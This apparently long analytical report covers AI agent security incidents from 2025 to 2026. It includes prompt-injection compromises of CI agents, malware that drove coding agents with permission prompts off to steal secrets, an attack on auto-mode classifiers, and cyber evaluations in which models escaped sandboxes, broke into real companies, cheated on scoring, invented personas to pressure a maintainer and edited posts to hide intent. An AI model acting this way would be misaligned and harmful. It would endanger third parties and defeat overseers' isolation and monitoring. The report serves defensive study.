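In a pipeline, the operator has to approve the agent's tools in advance, because nobody is at the screen. The agent reads text from strangers, and the workflow gives it credentials for the project. *GitInject* (2026) uses Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out.

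In December 2025, Rein Daelman reported in *PromptPwnd* that the security firm Aikido had found the pattern at at least five Fortune 500 companies, in workflows that used Gemini CLI, Claude Code, Codex or GitHub's AI service. The figure is the number of companies with the flaw, not the number that attackers had broken into. Aikido sells a scanner for such flaws.

One of the affected projects was Google's own repository for Gemini CLI. Google had limited the agent there to commands for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. Aikido tested the agent on a private copy of the project with test credentials. Instructions hidden in an issue still led the agent to copy its access keys into the issue's text, where anyone could have read them in the public repository. Google fixed the flaw within four days of Aikido's report.

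By default, the Claude Code and Codex workflows run only when the person who triggers them has permission to change the project, but one setting opens them to everybody. Daelman considers that setting extremely dangerous in Claude Code, because Aikido could almost always obtain a privileged token from a workflow that used it. Codex also gives up administrator rights by default, so an operator would have to undo two protections. The makers of both tools had built the limit into the product, as critics wanted Anyscale to do with Ray. But an agent that sorts bug reports from strangers has to let those strangers start it, so its operators, like many of Ollama's, had a reason to turn the limit off.

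### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude Code sorted new issues. They let any GitHub user start the workflow and gave the agent access to a command line.

Cline's maintainers had taken some precautions. The workflow's GitHub token had restricted permissions, and the only other secret the agent could reach directly was Cline's key for Anthropic's service. In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan explained why this wasn't enough. GitHub lets workflows store files in a shared cache to save time. An intruder who took over the issue-sorting agent could replace files there, and the job that published Cline's nightly test version would later load them. That job's publishing credentials also worked for the regular version. The maintainers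 had in effect assumed that the two jobs were isolated.

Khan took over the agent on a copy of the project to demonstrate the problem, reported it to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach them. He published his findings on 9 February. The same day, Cline removed the agent workflows, stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache and began replacing its credentials. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan they had working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all of them.

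In fact, it had deleted the wrong publishing token for npm. On 17 February someone used the remaining one to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, with an added instruction to install OpenClaw. The version was available for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). The count is plausible, because the program has about 90,000 downloads in a normal week, or some 4,300 every eight hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026). As with the MCP download figures, the number of machines was probably lower. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, and Cline's editor extensions were not affected.

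The harm was small because the intruder installed a legitimate program, but they could have used the same token to deliver one that stole passwords. No one has proven that the intruder got in through the issue-sorting agent, but Khan calls it the most obvious path and found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February.

Cline told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable". It revoked the right token and changed its npm publishing so that GitHub verifies each publishing job, which removes the need for a long-lived token that someone could steal. The AI Incident Database lists Anthropic among the alleged developers of the system and Cline as its deployer. Cline appears mostly responsible, because it had turned off the default that kept strangers out. The people who downloaded version 2.3.0 had no part in that decision and no practical way to know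 about it.

### Options that skip every prompt

Developers can also turn off all permission prompts on their own machines. Claude Code's option for this is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and one of Codex's is `--yolo`. Anthropic says in its manual to use the mode only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines, where the agent can't cause damage. OpenAI marks its version "not recommended". Claude Code has a built-in sandbox for shell commands, but Anthropic warns that it isn't enough by itself for unattended runs, because it doesn't constrain the agent's other tools.

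These warnings address the person who starts the agent, but in August 2025 malware started it. The attacker got in through an insecure workflow belonging to Nx, a popular tool for building software. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* dates the workflow to 21 August. Khan pointed out the flaw publicly that evening, and the Nx team tried to undo the change the next day, but the insecure version remained accessible. The attacker used it to steal the project's npm token and published malicious versions of Nx on 26 August. They stayed online for just over five hours according to Kurmi's *s1ngularity* (2025), or a little over four according to Safety's timeline.

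When a developer installed one of these versions, the malware looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. Snyk reports that the malware ran them with their permission prompts disabled and asked them to search for cryptocurrency wallets, login keys and other secrets. *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025) cites research by Wiz showing that about half of the compromised systems had such a tool. Theft through the agents succeeded less than a quarter of the time because the models' safeguards blocked many of the requests.

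The malware already ran under the developer's account and could have searched the files itself, so the agents gave it no new privileges, but they spared its author the work of programming the search. With permission prompts off, the model's refusals were the main obstacle left in the agent, which supports the view that a model should behave well even when the safeguards around it fail.

### Sandboxes and auto mode

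If people don't read approval prompts, a tool's maker can restrict the agent with a sandbox or have software review its actions. OpenAI describes a default mode in which Codex can edit files and run routine commands inside the project but needs approval to go beyond it or use the network. The sandbox's limits don't depend on anyone's intentions, so a persuasive instruction in a file doesn't change them. But Anthropic notes that every new capability has to be configured, and that any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

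Anthropic's auto mode, introduced in March 2026, takes the second approach. A classifier, which is another language model, decides whether an action may go ahead. Reading files and editing within the project don't need its approval. For most other actions, a fast check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower one reconsiders what the first has blocked. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read, so hidden instructions in a web page can't directly influence its decision. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent if anything looks suspicious. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to ask the user, or stop if there is no user to ask.

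Anthropic has published several error rates.

| What the classifier reviewed | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4 per cent by mistake |
| Real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed 17 per cent |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed 5.7 per cent |
| The dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | 1,053 | Missed 11 per cent |
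| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Not published | Missed 12 per cent, then 7 per cent after improvements |

The second row matters most for everyday use, and it is the least certain. Its 17 per cent is only about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

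At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent per action, a session with 100 reviewed actions has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm. A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason for the block and tries another way.

In the study of paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only six of the 116 it allowed. If both had reviewed every command, 110 would still have got through. Inattentive approval therefore adds almost nothing to auto mode, though the study can't show what a careful reviewer would add.

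Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and another model graded the harm.

At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended isolated environments. The company's engineers wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure" and called it arguably a step backwards for someone who read every prompt carefully. Soon afterwards, on 14 August 2026, it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. This is compatible with the earlier warning, because Anthropic was now comparing the classifier with a typical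 user instead of a careful one. It still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

Auto mode suits a developer's own session better than a pipeline like Cline's. Its classifier uses the user's messages to determine what the user has authorised, but Cline's workflow inserted the title of each issue into the agent's instructions. With auto mode on, the classifier would have received a title written by a stranger as part of the user's request. It might still have blocked the resulting command, but it could not have relied on the difference between the user's words and the stranger's.

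### Friendly Fire: agents reviewing hostile code

On 8 July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the research organisation AI Now Institute (2026) published an attack on auto mode and on auto-review, the similar mode in Codex. They called it Friendly Fire because it worked on agents checking other people's code for security problems, a use that both companies advertise.

The researchers tested four versions of Claude Code, using the models Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and one version of Codex with GPT-5.5. Each was a standard installation on Linux with the automatic mode switched on. They took a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up locations, and added a harmful program disguised as a security checker. The project's documentation recommended running it. They then asked the agent to test the library's security.

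The agents found the recommendation, examined the program, judged it safe and ran it without asking the user. Milanov and Khlaaf had designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, but it worked unchanged on the other models. In some runs Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files didn't belong to the original library, and in others Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match the supplied source code, but both still ran it. The institute reports that the attack succeeded repeatedly but doesn't give a success rate.

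By default, auto mode's classifier trusts only the repository in which the user is working, though the user can add other trusted sources. This default may help explain the result. It is sensible for a company's own project but wrong for a security review, where the user has doubts about the repository itself. The standard rules also require the classifier to block code copied from outside repositories, but they didn't prevent the attack.

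In July 2026, a test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs had very different results. None of 720 attempts at prompt injection succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5 in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's auto-review. But an average of only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the Claude models even with permission checks off, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance rather than the classifier's effect. A fixed set of attacks can also miss one that works, as Friendly Fire had just shown with Sonnet 5.

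The attack fell outside both companies' policies for reporting security flaws. The institute told them about it anyway and offered to help them reproduce it, but its account records no reply from either. The institute recommends that nobody use an agent on untrusted material if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach a security-critical system, including its own host machine. It doesn't consider a sandbox sufficient protection, and cites two flaws in Claude Code's sandbox. However, the researchers didn't try to break out of a sandbox in this study, so their results are a good reason not to review strangers' code with an agent on a machine that holds passwords, but weaker evidence against doing it in a disposable virtual machine with no secrets and no network connection.

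### The trust check that Cursor left off

Workspace trust is an older protection against hostile repositories in VS Code, the Microsoft editor on which Cursor is based. When someone opens an unfamiliar folder, the editor prompts them to say whether they trust the folder's authors. If they don't, it opens the folder in a restricted mode, which disables or limits AI agents, the terminal, automatic tasks and extensions, according to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*.

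Cursor inherited this check but ships with it off. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) showed that a project can include a task that runs as soon as someone opens the folder, so opening a stranger's project in Cursor just to read the code could run a program with the developer's privileges. Imperva's *Cursor's Magic Comes with a Catch* found that a user had raised the same problem in November 2023, and that the maintainer had replied by explaining how to turn the check on.

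Cursor's reason is that restricted mode breaks the AI features people use the editor for. Its manual recommends a basic text editor for code they don't trust. Cursor has a point, since users who wanted those features would probably click through the prompt. But the prompt appears once for a new folder, not dozens of times a day, and Claude Code's users were much more willing to reject a plan than a single command. Cursor could also keep the AI features working by blocking only the automatic tasks by default, a setting that Oasis recommends.

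In July 2026, Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026) reported a related flaw in which Cursor on Windows would run a malicious program named `git.exe` if someone opened a project with that file in its main folder. Mindgard had first told the company in December 2025. Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) said the flaw fell outside the company's bug bounty programme, citing a "shared responsibility model" under which customers decide which repositories to open and Cursor provides controls such as workspace trust. The company accepted blame for not answering the researchers promptly.

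In August, Cursor released version 3.13.25, which fixed the flaw by making the editor ignore any copy of Git inside the open project. The fix protects every user who updates, even those who don't know about workspace trust. Zed, a competing editor, went further after Mindgard reported flaws in it. It now opens new projects in restricted mode until the user grants permission. Cursor's manual still listed workspace trust as disabled by default in September 2026.

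## Cyber evaluations run with safeguards switched off

Anthropic tells users of Claude Code to switch off its permission prompts only in an isolated environment. AI companies also rely on isolation when they test how well their models can break into computers, because they run these tests without the filters and monitors that protect the released product. In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real companies' systems during such tests. Anthropic's test environments had never been isolated, while OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was meant to hold them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately left its tests connected to the internet.

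### Why testers remove the safeguards

A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise. The tester invents a company, builds a small network for it and hides a piece of secret text, the flag, on one of the machines. The model has to break in and find the flag by any method it can. Deployed safeguards are meant to stop this kind of work, so a test with them switched on would measure the safeguards rather than what the model could do for a criminal who got past them. Anthropic and OpenAI also use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

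Anthropic ran cybersecurity evaluations on models that still had their safety training but lacked the classifiers and monitoring that come with the released versions. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) says that testing this way is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

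The tests put unusual strain on that layer because they reward a model for persisting and finding ways around obstacles, and companies run them many thousands of times. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A tester who closely watched a few hundred runs would probably have seen nothing wrong.

### The open connection in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records and stopped its cyber evaluations. On 30 July it reported three incidents, all in environments built by Irregular, an outside firm that creates security tests and helps run them.

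Every prompt told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines had a live connection because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. Neither noticed until the July review. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts, which it found in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic, this turned up the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. The search evidently detects incidents like those four, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds, because nobody knows how many of them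 Claude would have recognised.

| Model | How it came to look outside the exercise | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable | Broke into an outsider's machine, changed settings and read one person's private information |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Took passwords and several hundred rows of data, and deleted a user account |
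| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to win by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public directory of Python software | Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application |

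The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. PyPI removed the package in under an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations affected in the first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

Two of the four incidents began after the exercise had become impossible. The version of Opus 4.6 detected this and tried to end the task, but a bug in Anthropic's test software kept the command from working. The model tried seven more times. The tests therefore depended on an available target and a way for the model to stop, as well as on isolation.

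### How OpenAI's models got out

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes that could not connect to the internet directly. The agents could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and this service had its own internet connection. They found previously unknown flaws in the service and used them to get out.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Both were working on ExploitGym, a hard set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they also used the package service as a message board to share discoveries and stolen passwords. OpenAI had several chances to notice. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

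| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The information did not reach the people who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym and the message board | The staff on call advised that the run need not stop |
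| 5 July | Responders found that an intruder had gained administrator's rights over the package service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual use of the service's accounts | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, one day after the restart. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained passwords and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service, and used someone's account at a company OpenAI does not name. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. The company reconstructed more than 17,000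 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The agents were trying to pass the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most agents had already found the right flag by cheating, but they had read that ExploitGym also checks how a flag was obtained, so they kept looking for a legitimate solution to copy. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, and the break-in could not have raised their scores.

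METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the agents' behaviour separately. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises their work, which METR carried out at OpenAI over six days without payment. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were trying to find out how the scoring program worked, which fits OpenAI's account. They also found that 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, which is a problem for any such investigation because transcripts are the main record of what an agent did.

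The flaws in the package service were new, so OpenAI could not have patched them in advance. But by 27 June, two weeks before agents in this evaluation entered Hugging Face, OpenAI knew they were using that service to move through the network. From then on, it could no longer reasonably assume that the agents were isolated, and the safeguards that might have compensated for the failed isolation were still off.

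### Deliberate internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. A human attacker can look things up and download tools, so a model tested without a connection may appear less dangerous than it is. AISI also had the companies' filters against hacking switched off, which it was allowed to do as a trusted tester.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project, invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make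 them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change.

AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases only a person's vigilance prevented it. The institute had not been monitoring the evaluation itself, but its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

AISI had assumed that a model with internet access would use it only to fetch tools. The agents never tried to break out of their sandbox, so isolation did not fail, but that assumption did. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told. AISI writes that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. An assumption about how a tool will be used can therefore fail in an unchanged setting if the tool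 becomes more capable.

Mistakes in the prompt also explain part of this behavior. In a number of runs, they led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But some agents behaved the same way even with the correct instructions.

AISI has since stopped granting internet access by default. Testers now have to justify it each time, and the institute is building controls that restrict what an agent can reach. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm regardless of whether the models "behave as expected".

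### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. On this view, Claude understandably mistook the real companies it found for part of the simulation, because the prompt had ruled out internet access and these exercises normally include realistic detail.

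In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is already doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of the model the responses Mythos 5 had received from the systems it contacted, one response at a time. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the responses came from real systems, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly said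 so for only 1 per cent in the original run.

The researchers also resampled transcripts by returning to a chosen point, changing something the model had just read, and having it continue from there many times. When they added stronger signs of a real network just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time in either case. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 per cent of runs.

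Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part. It acted against the company in 69 per cent of runs without added evidence that the business was real, and in 67 per cent with it. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23 per cent, nearly all of which involved only reading, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

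Resampling also weakened July's most encouraging finding. The internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that newer models might respond better. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within the next ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. But when the instructions offered a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target.

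These experiments have limits. Each replay starts partway through a transcript, so the model's context already contains hours of its own earlier behaviour, and another model generates the responses it gets from then on. Language models also graded most of the results. Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. It also examined the models' internal activity and found weak signs that Mythos 5 may have been less certain than it claimed, but considers this evidence inconclusive.

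Anthropic's training decisions also bear on its responsibility. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that contained a legitimate obstacle and rewarded the model only for accepting failure, and one without them. The version without these tasks scored slightly worse on the safety tests of the time, but within normal variation. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, although it has not found a single root cause.

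The July explanation was incomplete but not wrong. Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Later evidence indicates that a better-behaved model would probably have stopped sooner in the same faulty environment.

### Repeating the behaviour in simulation

Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built simulated exercises with similar faults. In one, the model could reach the flag only by going outside the permitted targets. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious code, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. By this measure, 82 per cent of Mythos 5's runs were severely harmful, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, 12 per cent.

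A second exercise tested whether models would try to escape a sandbox during ordinary programming work. Mythos 5 tried in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try, but its chart shows that the older Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rate of 70 per cent.

These figures don't estimate how often a model would cause harm in real use. The program that ran the exercises was meant to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often a real task combines an impossible goal with unclear limits. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning also described the situation as fake in some way, which it was. It is hard to tell from a simulation whether a model would never attack a real company or would call any company simulated when that suits the task.

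AISI's researchers addressed this difficulty when they replicated the July runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models. They recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is the safer reading because Mythos 5 had used the same justification on the real internet.

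### Whether the missing safeguards would have worked

Both companies later ran their safeguards on the recorded transcripts. Anthropic found that the filters it ships with Fable 5 and Opus 5 to block hacking would have stopped all three of its main incidents. The filters triggered almost at once, probably because the prompt described an attack exercise. When the researchers scored only the model's actions, the filters still flagged more than 40 per cent of turns in each transcript, and one flag is enough to end a session.

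That result is reassuring about the released products, but it doesn't solve the problem with the tests. Testers remove the filter because it would stop every attack exercise at the first page, including the properly isolated ones.

Anthropic also tried two systems that look for agents going beyond their task. One was auto mode, the classifier that approves actions in Claude Code. The other was an offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterward and looks mainly for sabotage.

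| Incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | What the offline monitor did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66 per cent | Flagged about 1 per cent of actions, too few to catch the incident |
| Opus 4.7 | 55 per cent | Flagged about half of the actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7 per cent | Caught the incident, but probably only because the model itself described the harm |

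The monitor failed on Mythos 5 because it read the model's reasoning and accepted that the internet was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half of the actions. Auto mode's classifier never receives the agent's explanations, which probably helps explain why it did better. It scored low on the research model because that run looked like an ordinary exercise, and the classifier was instructed to let intended exercises proceed.

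OpenAI reports that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In a test built after the incident, using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions made OpenAI's models less likely to attack the surrounding systems, by a factor of up to 100 or more. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running during these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

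All these results come from the companies that make the safeguards, and OpenAI improved its monitor using what it had learned from the incident. OpenAI's estimate also assumes that an alert would have led someone to stop the run, but when an alert came on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, the staff on call let the run continue. OpenAI's new rule addresses this more directly than a better monitor would, because responders to the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

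### Responsibility between laboratory and test partner

OpenAI made the model, ran the test and operated the environment, so no partner shared responsibility for the isolation. The package service was another company's product and had flaws, but OpenAI chose to place it between the agents and the internet.

In Anthropic's case, Irregular built the environment and chose a name for the fictional company that turned out to belong to a real one. Anthropic supplied the models with safeguards off and wrote in the prompt that there was no internet access. Either company could have tested the connection beforehand or watched the runs. Anthropic said in July that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", while describing the cause as a misunderstanding between the two firms. Irregular began its own investigation.

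Anthropic's August account is a little more guarded. It says that the company's internal security was not a contributing factor, because the incidents took place in someone else's environment, but it also concedes that the company's security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The concession matters more because Anthropic decided to run the models without safeguards, which was acceptable only if the environment was closed. Anyone whose decision depends on a condition has a duty to check that it holds, even if another firm has promised to meet it.

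Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and says it follows them internally:

- The test runs in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape from the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access, so the tester can find the weak points.
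- The tester confirms that each exercise has a solution.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed.
- A monitor that knows those limits watches the run, alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model exceeds them.

If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. The practices do not apply to customers who use models with their normal safeguards, but Anthropic is preparing similar ones for partners who receive Mythos 5.

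One of the rules is that limits should be worded as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The old wording did not forbid the model from using the internet. Worse, once the connection turned out to work, it gave the model a reason to treat everything it reached online as simulated.

In July, Anthropic thought that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether. Its later experiments make that less certain. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when researchers inserted a reminder of the permitted targets just before a harmful step, but only 40 per cent of the time when they inserted it three turns earlier. A rule given at the start might work better than one inserted after the model has settled on a plan, but these runs went on for hundreds or thousands of actions.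 Like manuals for people, written limits help a model but their effect fades, so it is useful that the sandbox and the monitor don't depend on the model remembering them.

Anthropic's post does not explain how it will check that partners keep to the practices, so a laboratory could again assume that an environment is closed because its partner had agreed to provide a closed one. An outside investigation by METR may clarify how the first misunderstanding arose. Anthropic has given METR access to the transcripts and permission to question employees for an initial eight weeks. METR's October 2026 review is separate. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's August risk report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

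## ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and Cobalt Strike: attack tools built for authorised testers

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report weaknesses before criminals find them. The testers use programs such as ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and Cobalt Strike, which are safe only if the user has permission from the target's owner. In 2026 criminals began using free tools of this kind in which AI agents carry out most of the attack. The owners of two of these tools withdrew the code, but many copies stayed in circulation.

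### Why software cannot check for permission

Before a penetration test, the tester and the client agree which systems the tester may attack, by what methods and on which dates. Suppose a tester has permission to attack a shop's website until Friday night. If she runs her program again on Saturday, she may be committing a crime, even though the settings, the address and the website's replies are all the same as before.

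Programmers can build in partial checks. They can restrict a tool to a list of permitted addresses that the user enters. This prevents honest mistakes, such as a mistyped address, but a criminal will enter the victim's address. They can also require proof that the user controls the target, such as a code placed on the website, as some hosted scanning services do. This would stop most strangers, though it is awkward when the client rents the system from someone else. If the tool is open source, the user can delete the check.

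That last weakness separates attack tools from Ray and Redis. A default that closes a database to outsiders protects its operator, who may find it inconvenient but has no reason to bypass it. In an attack tool, the default would protect a third party from the operator. An enforced default works well against carelessness, but here the danger comes from operators who cause harm deliberately.

The language model inside the tool is no better at detecting unauthorised use, because the operator chooses how to describe the task. The FBI examined copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled and found that most used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of the bureau's alert, attributes this to the models' capability, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing".

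### ARTEX and the South Korean banks

ARTEX is an agent framework for penetration testing. It has no model of its own, so the user connects one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. The user then describes a goal in ordinary language, and the program divides the work among several agents that specialise in different parts of an intrusion, from surveying the target to copying out its data.

A developer known as Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub, probably on 26 July 2026. *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (YAC News, 2026) gives that date, citing Censys, and the FBI also says July. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) dates the release to August. The FBI traces criminal use back to at least August, so attackers adopted the program within a few weeks.

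Autumn-27 released ARTEX under the AGPL, an open-source licence that lets anyone run, change and share a program for any purpose. People who distribute a changed version must share its source code, and nobody can revoke the licence of someone who keeps to its conditions. The developer wanted people to use ARTEX only for authorised tests, but this was not a licence term, so someone who used it to steal from a bank would not necessarily breach the licence, even though they would be committing a crime.

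In late September, attackers began stealing customer data from South Korean banks. By 9 October, at least nine banks had reported attacks or been named in the press as targets, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). On 7 October, the security company CrowdStrike said the suspect was most likely a 26-year-old in China who had used ARTEX with Claude Code.

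Autumn-27 responded the next day with a statement on GitHub that did not mention the banks. It said that ARTEX was meant to help organisations test their own security, and that the developer opposed illegal use and was not responsible for it. The developer would release no more public versions and give no support. *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'* (Cox, 2026) quotes the developer as calling the misuse "entirely counter to my original intent".

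There is no evidence that this was untrue, but a developer can sincerely intend one use and still have good reason to expect another. By July 2026 security researchers had already reported criminal interest in HexStrike AI and criminal use of CyberStrikeAI, two free tools with much the same purpose. Autumn-27 still released ARTEX to everyone without screening users, so the stated purpose was the only safeguard against criminal use. The developer's denial of responsibility also goes further than Anyscale's position on Ray. Anyscale had told operators how to protect themselves, whereas the banks did not choose the tool and could not have followed any instructions that came with it.

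### What the FBI alert establishes

The FBI published its alert on 13 November, five weeks after the developer's statement. The alert listed targets in ten sectors, including finance, government, defence, energy and healthcare. The attacks on South Korean financial institutions had exposed personal information on about 67,000 people. In some intrusions, the attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

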